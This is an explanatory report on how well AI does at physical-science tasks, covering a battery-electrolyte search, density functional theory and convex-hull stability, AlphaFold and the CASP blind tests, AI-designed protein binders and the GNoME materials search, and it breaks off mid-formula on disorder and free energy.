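# AI progress on physical-science tasks: protein structure, materials and chemical synthesis

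## What are physical-science tasks, and how is AI's success on them measured?

A physical-science task is a scientific task whose answer must ultimately be checked by a measurement or experiment on matter. Examples include working out a protein's three-dimensional shape, finding a crystal that conducts lithium ions, and finding a series of reactions that yields a drug molecule. A digital benchmark, by contrast, is a set of test problems, such as programming problems or mathematical proofs, whose answers a computer or human grader can check without an experiment. Both kinds of task need a verifier, which is the means of checking whether an answer is right. Checking a program may take only a suite of tests that runs in seconds, while checking a new metal compound may require an arc furnace, a week of heating at 1,000 °C and a specialist to interpret the resulting X-ray pattern.

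Work on new molecules and materials has four steps. Researchers predict a structure or property, design a candidate that should have the properties they want, make it, and test it. The steps overlap, since designing often means predicting the properties of a very large number of candidates and keeping the best. But each step uses different data and has its own way of verifying results, and AI has progressed much further on some steps than on others.

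### One battery material through all four steps

A battery's electrolyte carries ions (electrically charged atoms) back and forth between the electrodes. In ordinary lithium-ion batteries it is a flammable organic liquid. Replacing it with a solid could make batteries safer and let them store more energy, according to *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (Cheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, searched for such a solid and reported the result in *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Most earlier studies of this kind had stopped at predictions. This one "goes all the way from start to finish", said Shyue Ping Ong, a materials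 scientist who was not involved in the study, in Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery*.

To design candidate materials, the team used a program to replace the ions in known crystal structures from a database with others of the same charge, drawn from 54 elements. This produced 32.6 million candidates, which the team then narrowed down through a series of predictions.

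| Requirement | Candidates left | What decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a known type of crystal structure | 32,598,079 | Substitution program |
| Stable | 589,609 | Machine-learned energy model |
| Contains enough lithium, blocks electrons | 8,795 | Composition, machine-learned model |
| Survives battery voltages | 583 | Machine-learned energy model |
| Still looks stable, lithium moves easily | 147 | Quantum calculation, simulation with machine-learned forces |
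| Cheap, soft and light | 23 | Simple rules, machine-learned model |
| Worth trying in the laboratory | 4 | The researchers |
| Forms the predicted structure | 1 | X-ray diffraction |

The screening took less than 80 hours on about a thousand virtual machines. The chemists then made the candidates by hand. They weighed out powdered chlorides in a glovebox full of argon, ground them with a mortar and pestle, pressed the powder into pellets, sealed the pellets in quartz and heated them for five hours. They tested the products by X-ray diffraction, which reveals how the atoms in a crystal are arranged from the way it scatters X-rays. Three of the four attempts, at Li₅YCl₈, Li₇Y₂Cl₁₃ and a new form of Li₃YCl₆, produced the same well-known form of Li₃YCl₆ instead. The fourth, Na₂LiYCl₆, gave a pattern that matched the prediction, although the team was still collecting single-crystal data to confirm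 it.

The chemists then measured the conductivity of Na₂LiYCl₆ at 100 °C and got 0.0022 millisiemens per centimetre. That is roughly a fiftieth of the 0.12 simulated for room temperature, even though ions should move faster at 100 °C. Some of the difference may come from the sample, since a cold-pressed powder has boundaries between its grains and the simulated crystal had none. Lithium did help, since the new compound conducted about 37 times as well as its lithium-free parent, Na₃YCl₆.

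Microsoft's *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024) described the project as a process cut "from years to weeks to just days", but only the screening took days. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported the researchers' caution that the material might not work at scale. Cheng and colleagues stress that, besides conducting ions, a practical solid electrolyte must block electrons, resist chemical attack, withstand mechanical stress, suit a manufacturing process and keep good contact with both electrodes.

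### Specialised and general-purpose models

The models that screened the chlorides were specialised models. A specialised model does one scientific task, and its developers train it on scientific data by adjusting it until its outputs match known answers. Developers trained the energy model this way on calculated energies and forces for 117,970 materials. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is also a specialised model. A general-purpose model is a large language model, with or without tools, that people use for many tasks. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then refine it with human feedback and with problems whose answers they can check.

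Specialised models do most of the predicting and designing. General-purpose models have so far been used mainly for the reading, planning and coding around an experiment. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar division in battery research, where models of the forces between atoms let researchers simulate larger pieces of material for longer, and language models gather results scattered across thousands of papers.

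AI help with making materials is newer. Predictions of new materials outpace syntheses by orders of magnitude, and *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment that compares synthesis recipes from language models with recipes from people. Published papers often leave out details that decide whether a recipe works, which limits what a model can learn from them. To test predictions, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues directed Anthropic's language model Claude to write analysis code, search the literature and fit X-ray data in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026). People still melted the metals in that study, although automated laboratories can now make and measure some materials.

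### Four ways of scoring, from weakest to strongest

The easiest way to test a model is to set aside part of an existing dataset, train the model on the rest and measure its errors on the part it never saw. Such tests depend on data that scientists spent decades collecting and curating, as Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*. The energy model that Chen and colleagues trained had an error of about 30 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom on held-out materials, close to the thermal energy of an atom at room temperature (around 26 meV). The four chlorides lay only 15 to 39 meV per atom from the line that separates stable from unstable compounds, so an error of this size can easily put a compound on the wrong side. The held-out energies were also calculated, so the score measured agreement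 with calculations rather than with experiments.

Another weakness of held-out data is that they usually resemble the training data, so a good score on them is poor evidence of generalisation, meaning accuracy on cases unlike those the model learned from. The battery project's energy model, for example, learned only from perfectly ordered crystals, yet many of the best lithium conductors are disordered. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) gives a starker example from physics. A model predicted the paths of planets with high accuracy, but the forces it predicted did not match the true ones, which showed that it had not learned Newton's law of gravity.

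Simulation can score candidates for which no data exist. The standard method is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation of a material's or molecule's energy and properties. Quantum mechanics in principle fixes the energy of any arrangement of atoms, but every electron repels every other, so the computation needed for an exact solution grows very rapidly with the number of electrons. DFT replaces the joint behaviour of all the electrons with a much simpler quantity, the electron density, which is the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. A theorem from the 1960s shows that the density determines the lowest energy, but nobody has a usable exact expression for one term in that energy, the exchange–correlation energy. Physicists approximate it, and different approximations give different answers. Di Gianluca and colleagues had three candidates that were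 stable under one common approximation but unstable by 23 to 28 meV per atom under another.

To get from energy to stability, researchers compare a compound with its competitors. Take the atoms in the candidate and ask for the lowest energy they could reach as a mixture of other compounds and pure elements. Plotted for every composition, those lowest energies trace out what materials scientists call the convex hull. The margin of stability is then

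ΔH_f − C(x),

where ΔH_f is the candidate's formation energy per atom (its energy relative to the pure elements) and C(x) is the height of the hull at the candidate's composition x, computed without the candidate itself. If the margin is negative, the atoms have nothing to gain by separating into other phases. If it is positive, separation would lower their energy.

The calculation describes an ordered crystal at absolute zero, but synthesis takes place at high temperatures, and heat favours disorder, in which two elements share the same sites at random. About half of the entries in the main database of known inorganic crystals contain some disorder. The hull also includes only the competing compounds that someone has computed. Of the 31 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues found in more than one database, 14 were stable in one and unstable in another. A specialised model trained to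 imitate DFT adds its own errors but is much faster.

Blind prediction scores models against experimental results rather than simulations. Scientists submit their predictions before the results are public, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training and its developers cannot tune it to the test. The best-known example is CASP, a recurring assessment of protein structure prediction in which AlphaFold 2 excelled in 2020. Blind tests cover only the first of the four steps, and their targets are limited to things that already exist and that a laboratory has been able to measure.

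The most demanding evidence comes from experiments on the AI's own proposals. The usual score is the hit rate, the share of proposed candidates that pass an experimental test. For the chlorides, the hit rate was one in four if the test is whether they have the predicted structure, but it is unknown if the test is whether they work in a commercial battery. Hit rates depend heavily on how researchers choose the candidates. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 compounds it had predicted within a single chemical family, and another that made none of 15 in a different family.

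Hit rates depend just as much on what counts as a success. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of them was new. In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues stood by 36 of the successes and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. A hit rate therefore means little without its denominator and its definition of success. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and independently confirmed claims separately, which seems right because these counts can differ widely.

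### When a stable material does not form

Whether a predicted "new stable material" counts as a success depends on the test. Two large databases list GdFeGe₃, a compound of gadolinium, iron and germanium, as stable by 19 and 31 meV per atom, so it succeeds by the standard of simulation. But when Di Gianluca and colleagues melted the three elements together in the right proportions, they got three known compounds and no GdFeGe₃. (A further simulation, of the crystal's vibrations, did suggest that the predicted structures would be unstable.) When they tried to make Hf₂MoIr, the metals formed a crystal, but molybdenum and iridium, which were predicted to occupy separate sites, remained mixed even after a week at 1,000 °C. In all, the group attempted 34 compounds that the databases listed as stable or nearly so. Eight formed an ordered compound of the intended composition, and three were new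 by the strictest count, which excludes any composition mentioned in earlier papers.

The hull does not measure synthesizability, which is whether anyone can make a proposed material or molecule by a known or findable procedure. Stability is a useful clue to synthesizability, but neither guarantees the other. Na₂LiYCl₆, for example, seems to have formed even though calculations put it 15 meV per atom on the unstable side. Designers of generative models, which propose new structures directly, face the same problem. Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025), in *AI4X Roadmap*, call for these models to be based on synthesizability instead of idealised crystals.

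AI's record on physical-science tasks is very uneven so far. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, recalls in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that the first AlphaFold led the world in 2018 but was still too inaccurate to be useful. In 2020, he writes, its successor had "essentially solved" the problem of predicting protein structure. In 2026, most of a list of supposedly stable metal compounds would not form. The reasons AI has succeeded quickly at some tasks and not others matter for forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, though forecasters' exact definitions differ. Better batteries and new drugs have to go through all four steps, so forecasters who rely only on digital benchmarks are assuming that AI will speed up making and testing about as much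 as it has sped up prediction.

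## Why did protein structure prediction advance so fast, and where does it still fail?

AI has come closest to replacing experiments in physical science when predicting the shape of a single protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred small molecules of twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a compact shape that largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but measuring the folded shape takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). When that paper introduced AlphaFold 2, biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins and knew the sequences of billions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021)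 reported that experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

One way to predict a protein's structure is to simulate the forces between its atoms as the chain folds. According to Jumper and colleagues, this had worked poorly even for proteins of moderate size because the simulations need too much computation and sufficiently accurate models of the forces are hard to produce. AlphaFold 2 instead draws on a large collection of protein sequences produced by evolution and another of structures measured in laboratories.

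### How AlphaFold 2 turns a sequence into a structure

The program starts by searching databases for similar proteins, mostly from other organisms. It lines up their sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. One of the databases, which the team built, holds 2.2 billion sequences grouped into 66 million families. If laboratories have measured the structures of a few relatives, the program also uses those structures as templates.

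The alignment contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. Suppose two amino acids far apart along the chain touch in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and the other with a negative charge. A mutation that reverses the first charge makes the protein less stable, but a second mutation that reverses the other can repair the damage. Organisms with both mutations do well, so over many generations the two columns tend to change together. Biologists call this co-evolution, and the first AlphaFold already relied on it in 2018, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains. The evidence is noisy, since two positions can also vary together because both touch a third. With enough related sequences, though, the correlated pairs indicate which parts of the chain lie close together, and a long list of close pairs leaves few possible folds.

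A neural network then refines this evidence. It works on two tables. One is the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions, describing how the two amino acids relate in space. The network passes information back and forth between the tables through 48 successive blocks, which the team named the Evoformer. Distances in a real object must be consistent, so if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. The designers therefore made the network update each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of the triangles that the pair belongs to.

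The final part of the network turns the table of pairs into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid body with a position and an orientation, starts with all of them at a single point, and moves them into place step by step. The chain can break along the way, so the network can correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. The program then feeds the result back into the network, making four passes in all. The network finds the final shape of some proteins within the first few blocks. Its prediction for ORF8, a small but difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, changed repeatedly and took nearly the full depth of the network to settle.

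The network learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive where structural biologists deposit the structures they measure. The team used structures released up to April 2018 and adjusted the network until the atoms it predicted lay close to the measured ones. To get more out of a limited archive, the team also hid random parts of each alignment during training and made the network fill them in, which pushed it to learn how positions depend on one another. The team then used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences, and trained a new network on a mixture of these predictions (three-quarters of the examples) and measured structures. The method still depended on the measured structures, and Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits the achievement partly to decades of experimental structure determination.

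Along with each structure, AlphaFold 2 estimates its own accuracy for every amino acid. The estimate predicts how the structure would score on a standard test that checks the distances between nearby atoms. On 10,795 protein chains not seen in training, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.76. Biologists can therefore see which parts of a prediction to rely on, and protein designers use similar estimates to decide which designs to make.

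### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 2 could represent only chains of amino acids, but proteins work by binding to other things, including DNA, metal ions and drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts the joint structure of all of these. AlphaFold 3 gives the alignment much less weight, processing it in only four blocks, and uses most of its computation on the table of pairs.

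AlphaFold 3 also switched to producing coordinates by diffusion, the method behind many image generators. During training, the developers add random noise to the atom positions of a known structure, and the network learns to restore them. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a structure remains. The method works directly on atom positions and needs no special rules for amino acids, so it can handle almost any molecule.

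Because AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model, it can invent a plausible fold for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. The team reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which show such stretches as loose loops, to the training data. AlphaFold 3 also sometimes places atoms on top of each other. In 4.4% of cases on one benchmark of drug-like molecules, it gave part of the molecule the wrong handedness, producing a mirror image of the correct arrangement. It made this basic chemical error even though the network received the correct handedness as an input.

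### The blind test and its score

The evidence that these programs work comes mainly from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories to suggest proteins whose structures the laboratories are about to determine, then send the sequences to anyone who wants to compete. Independent assessors judge the predictions. The 2024 round, CASP16, drew 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions on 101 targets, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026).

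CASP's usual score for single proteins is GDT_TS, which stands for global distance test, total score. A computer overlays the predicted chain on the measured one as well as it can and checks how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its true position. The score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If a prediction puts 70% of the amino acids within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, it scores 89.5. A simple average of the errors would let one badly placed loose end spoil an otherwise excellent prediction, whereas GDT_TS just counts that end as wrong. The score takes no account of side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone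 and often do the chemistry.

Accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and methods still could not predict difficult proteins well, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. Accuracy rose in 2018 with the first AlphaFold and much more in 2020 with the second. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2's median backbone error in the 2020 CASP assessment, CASP14, was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. The median GDT_TS for the best prediction of each target that year was above 90 out of 100.

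Since then the score has hardly moved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a small gain in 2022 and almost none in 2024, despite the arrival of AlphaFold 3. They attribute this to errors in the experiments, which mean that even a perfect prediction would not match a measured structure exactly. The evidence mostly supports this explanation. The best predictions have stopped improving while the number of poor ones keeps falling, as one would expect if experimental error limits the score. Predicted structures are also sometimes good enough to reveal errors in measured ones, and in 2024 an assessor used them to suggest possible improvements to three measured structures. But nearly all the successful groups built on some version of AlphaFold, so a weakness common to all versions could also produce a plateau. The remaining failures are mostly large proteins. Of the 21 structures whose best score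 was below 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

### Harder targets

Many proteins work in groups, so biologists often need the structure of a complex, which contains several chains. CASP scores predicted complexes by their contacts, the pairs of amino acids that touch across the boundary between two chains. The score is 2pr / (p + r), where p is the share of predicted contacts that are real and r is the share of real contacts that the prediction includes. A perfect prediction gets 1. Accuracy jumped in 2022, when groups applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes. The median score reached about 0.8 in 2024, although the organisers suspect that slightly easier targets explain some of the latest gain. Nobody has measured the experimental ceiling for this score, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think it is probably higher than 0.8, which would leave room for improvement.

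Complexes of an antibody and its target are much harder to predict. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to bind to invaders, and many modern drugs are antibodies. Two proteins that have worked together in the same species for millions of years leave traces of co-evolution where they touch. The immune system develops an antibody within weeks, so the alignments contain no such traces. In 2024, even the best predictions were poor for three of the eight antibody complexes tested. The most successful group combined an older method, which fits the two surfaces together by physical rules, with very large numbers of AlphaFold runs. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's best-ranked antibody predictions also kept improving with more runs from different random starting points, up to 1,000. They did not see this for other kinds of molecule.

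For drug discovery, the important predictions concern ligands, small molecules that bind to a protein. A chemist wants to know a ligand's pose (where and how it sits in the protein) and its affinity (how tightly it binds). CASP16 tested these predictions against unpublished data from two drug companies. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, beat every competing group on poses, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Researchers usually count anything under 2.5 Å as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that 2.5 Å would satisfy a chemist choosing the next compound to make, and roughly half of the predictions met their stricter limit of 1 Å. The cases were also fairly easy, because 189 of the 228 complexes involved a single enzyme and the PDB already contained structures of the same proteins with other ligands.

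Affinity predictions did much worse. CASP scored them by Kendall's τ, which is the share of ligand pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The best result was 0.42, which means that about 71% of pairs were in the right order. The predictions did not improve when the organisers gave the groups the measured structures of the complexes, so a lack of accurate poses is not what currently limits affinity prediction.

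RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, carries genetic messages, but some RNA molecules also fold into shapes and do work of their own, as proteins do. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets, and almost every prediction was poor unless a similar known structure was available as a template. AlphaFold-style methods did no better than traditional ones. Most groups correctly predicted the standard pairs of RNA's chemical letters, which form the double helix, but not the unusual pairs. In one example, the closest prediction missed all six unusual pairs in the measured structure and added one that does not exist.

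Prediction is also weak for proteins that switch between several shapes as they work. Of ten such targets in 2024, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one prediction was accurate for a previously unseen shape. Training on the PDB probably contributes to this weakness, since a typical entry shows one static shape. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs bind to, is open when nothing is attached to it and closes around the drug, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

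The organisers built the 2026 round, CASP17, around these weak areas. CASP (2026) says the 2024 results suggest a "performance plateau" and asks for antibody complexes, ligands, RNA, flexible molecules, and proteins that are very large or have few known relatives. Some developers claim progress since 2024. According to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, the team behind ESMFold2, a model trained on billions of protein sequences, says the model beats AlphaFold 3 on complexes, including those with antibodies. At the end of November, Mao and Yang (2026) reported in the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Tianjin placed first in single proteins, complexes and immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines and selects among their results. First place is relative to other teams, so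 it doesn't show how closely the predictions matched experiment.

### How much of the difference comes from data?

These results are a natural experiment on the effect of training data, because most groups used similar methods for every category while the amount of data varied enormously. Single proteins have the most. The PDB released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this shortage is the most likely reason for the poor RNA results.

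The comparison is flawed because RNA and proteins differ in more than their data. Tests that change the data but keep the task the same give better evidence. Jumper and colleagues ran one by predicting the CASP14 proteins again with fewer sequences. Leaving out either of two large databases of environmental sequences lowered the average GDT_TS by less than 1 point, and leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins barely changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. In a larger set of proteins, accuracy fell sharply when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond 100 added little. The network thus needs a certain amount of evolutionary evidence to find the right fold, but not much more to refine it.

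General knowledge of physics and chemistry has so far been a poor substitute for training on measured structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs, could predict the structures of CASP16 targets without using any other neural network. The best agent averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 out of 100 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. Some of the benefit of the databases came from adapting known structures, because even with them the agents scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had no template, meaning no similar known structure to work from. OpenAI found the same weakness in its own models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, an internal model averaged 0.38 at predicting whole structures, while ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according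 to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

Researchers can test how well these models generalise by comparing their accuracy on protein–ligand complexes that resemble the training data with their accuracy on those that do not. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a benchmarking study in which the accuracy of this type of model fell sharply on novel complexes. That makes some of the most impressive published scores harder to interpret. For example, Abramson and colleagues showed that AlphaFold 3 clearly outperformed standard docking programs on 428 protein–ligand structures, even though only the docking programs had information from the measured structure. All of the structures were newer than AlphaFold 3's training data, but the team had not removed those that resembled older ones. Some of the model's abilities also peaked early in training and then declined, which the team thought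 was most likely because the network had begun to memorise the few examples it had.

Predictions of how antibodies bind are still unreliable, even though antibody structures are plentiful. When Abramson and colleagues grouped the protein chains in the PDB by sequence similarity, the two largest groups were antibodies. The difficulty seems to come from a lack of co-evolution between the antibody and its target. Abramson and colleagues, however, take AlphaFold 3's gains on antibodies as a sign that a model can learn the chemistry of an interface without evolutionary evidence. The CASP16 results suggest that this is only partly true so far. The number of structures is therefore too crude a measure of data, because it matters a great deal what the structures and sequences reveal about the question.

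The rival explanation is that RNA is inherently harder to predict. Its building blocks interact in different ways from amino acids, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most RNA molecules probably have no single preferred shape, at least when nothing is bound to them. Traditional methods, which rely less on training data, also fail on RNA without a template, but they failed on difficult proteins before 2020 too, so their failure doesn't favor either explanation. Both may be true, since a molecule that keeps changing shape is hard to predict and also hard to measure, which keeps the archive small.

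New data should help to show whether a shortage of training data explains these failures, at least for ligands. OpenBind, a British project, aims to produce 500,000 measured structures of proteins with ligands within five years. The developers of OpenFold3, a model of the same kind as AlphaFold 3, are working with drug companies to train it on the companies' unpublished structures. If models trained on such collections still fail on unfamiliar ligands, the data explanation will look much weaker. The companies' structures will stay private, so outsiders will need blind tests to check any claim of improvement. The question will probably take longer to settle for RNA, because measuring its structures is still expensive.

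### Designing proteins that bind

Structure prediction has also made it easier to invent proteins. A common goal is a binder, a protein that sticks to one chosen target, as an antibody does. One specialised model generates a shape that fits against the target, and a second reverses the prediction problem by proposing a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor then checks whether the sequence would fold and attach as intended, and designers order only the candidates with high confidence estimates for testing. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early projects had to test between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent ones need tens or hundreds.

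That paper reports an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models ran the whole design process using open-source specialised models, following a 16,000-word protocol written by people. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described a different kind of test, in which the language model's own reasoning and code produced the proteins' shapes. Specialised models still supplied the sequences for the new binders and helped choose which ones to test. The OpenAI figures below come from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

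| Designs | Tested | Bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with specialised models: new binders, 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |
| Of these, binders for the protein RBX1 | 90 | 28 | 31% |
| Earlier open competition: new binders for RBX1 | 245 | 9 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2: shapes for new binders, 5 targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| GPT-6.2: new gripping loops for six known antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |

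The rates are not directly comparable, because changing the loops of an antibody that already binds is much easier than designing one from scratch. The 70% therefore does not mean that antibody design is nearly solved. Results also varied by target. GPT-6.2's designs produced 18 hits against one target and a single hit against another, while Claude's produced none against a bacterial protein called MBP. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher hit rates than GPT-6.2's, though differences in filtering and definitions of success may affect the comparison.

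The RBX1 rows come closest to a fair comparison because they involve the same target. Claude's best binder also bound more tightly than the competition's winning design. Its dissociation constant, the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied, was 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 nanomolar for the winner on the same plate (lower is better). These figures can shift considerably between experiments. Adaptyv, the Swiss company that ran the competition, reported 25.7 nanomolar for the same winning design in the competition itself. Claude had some advantages over the competitors. Its reading list included reports on earlier competitions, and its targets came from a set that other designers had already worked on. Its success rates could be lower against less familiar proteins.

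Anthropic and OpenAI were both testing their own products, and Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories that measured Claude's designs, sells such tests. As precautions, Anthropic kept both laboratories from knowing which model had produced which design and included every failure in the published results. OpenAI's work has raised a separate doubt, because some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. In response, OpenAI cites a case in which its model proposed two sequences for one new shape. The sequences differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

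Progress on binders has been fast partly because they are unusually simple to make and test. Almost all proteins can be made by the same procedure, whereas each chloride in the battery project needed its own mixture of powders, and most still came out wrong. To make a protein, a machine assembles the DNA that encodes the design, and protein-making machinery taken from cells uses it to build the protein. At Adaptyv, 95% of Claude's designs came out as usable protein. To test them, the laboratory fixed each design to a sensor, washed the target over it at five concentrations, and recorded how much stuck. Adaptyv says a campaign takes a few weeks and costs a couple of thousand dollars, although Anthropic allowed up to $10,000 for computing alone when Claude designed against a single target.

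Cheap laboratory tests also improve the software. Before the experiment, Anthropic compared ways of ranking designs using 3,532 earlier designs, 391 of which had bound their targets in laboratory tests. A combination of three newer predictors separated binders from failures better than AlphaFold 3 did, and Claude used that ranking to choose its candidates. Nearly half of the designs ranked first bound their targets, compared with 27% overall. Failures are as useful as successes for improving the software, and researchers can collect thousands of both.

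The sensor detects only that two molecules stick together. Nobody determined the structure of any of Claude's binders attached to its target, so binding at the site Claude intended is still only a prediction. Adaptyv describes binding as an early step towards a medicine, which must also be stable, suit large-scale manufacture, have the right effect in living cells and be safe in patients. Those properties take longer to test than binding, and designers have far fewer results on them to learn from.

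## Can AI find new materials that can be made?

Unlike proteins, inorganic crystals such as the compounds in batteries and magnets have no common recipe, and a crystal's formula does not specify which powders to mix or how long to heat them. Much of the AI work on new materials has therefore gone into predicting whether a proposed crystal would be stable if it existed, which a computer can do without laboratory experiments. Researchers now have such predictions for millions of crystals. Laboratories have made only a small number of these crystals, and chemists still disagree about whether some of those were new.

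### How a computational search works

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known search of this kind, Google DeepMind's GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration). The team proposed new crystals mostly by swapping elements in known ones, as the Microsoft battery team did, but it allowed less obvious swaps and let a new element replace only some of the atoms of an old one. This gave more than a billion candidates. A second branch of the search started from chemical formulas alone. For each promising one, the team generated 100 random arrangements of the atoms and calculated where the atoms would settle.

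GNoME then estimated the energy of each candidate with a graph neural network, which treats a crystal as a network of atoms linked to their neighbours. Each atom's description starts as a label for its element. The model repeatedly updates each description using those of the atom's neighbours, then combines them all into a total energy. The first version learned from about 69,000 materials in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials properties, and its energy estimates were off by 21 meV per atom on average.

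The team ran DFT on the candidates with promising estimates and compared the resulting energies with those of competing phases. It then added the DFT results to the training data and repeated the process. DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the structures the model picked at the start and more than 80% after six rounds, by which time the average error had fallen to 11 meV per atom. For candidates given only as chemical formulas, the share rose from under 3% to 33%. Merchant and colleagues call these figures hit rates, but they are not comparable with experimental hit rates because DFT is also a calculation.

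The error fell as a power law in the amount of data, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same fraction. Getting more data required only computing time, because DFT calculations can label new crystals. In this respect the search for stable crystals is much more like a digital benchmark than laboratory work, which is probably a large part of why it moved so quickly.

### A worked example of energy above the hull

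The convex hull gives the lowest energy that a set of atoms could reach as a mixture of competing phases. A compound's energy above the hull is the energy per atom it would release by separating into that mixture. It is zero for a stable compound.

Take two imaginary elements, A and B, which form a known compound AB with a formation energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Someone proposes A₃B, and DFT gives it a formation energy of −0.17 eV per atom. The negative sign means that A₃B is more stable than separate lumps of A and B. But the four atoms in A₃B could also rearrange into one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A. Half of the atoms would then be in AB, and the average energy of the mixture would be

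½ × (−0.40) + ½ × 0 = −0.20 eV per atom.

The energy above the hull is therefore −0.17 − (−0.20) = 0.03 eV, or 30 meV, per atom. By this calculation A₃B should decompose.

If DFT had given −0.22 eV per atom instead, A₃B would have been 20 meV per atom below the old hull and part of a new one. But if someone later found A₂B, with a formation energy of −0.32 eV per atom, A₃B could separate into A₂B and A. Three-quarters of the atoms would be in A₂B, so the mixture would have an energy of −0.24 eV per atom. A₃B would then be 20 meV per atom above the hull, even though its own energy had not changed.

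This is why GNoME has two headline numbers. The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the materials already in the Materials Project. But their stability also depends on how they compare with one another, and only 381,000 were on the hull once the team included all the new crystals. The new crystals also displaced at least 5,000 older "stable" materials from the hull. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that later discoveries could displace theirs too.

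### What the calculation leaves out

The hull applies at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, the stable arrangement is the one with the lowest free energy, which takes disorder into account as well as energy. If two elements share a set of sites at random, in proportions x and 1 − x, the free energy changes by roughly

k_B T [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

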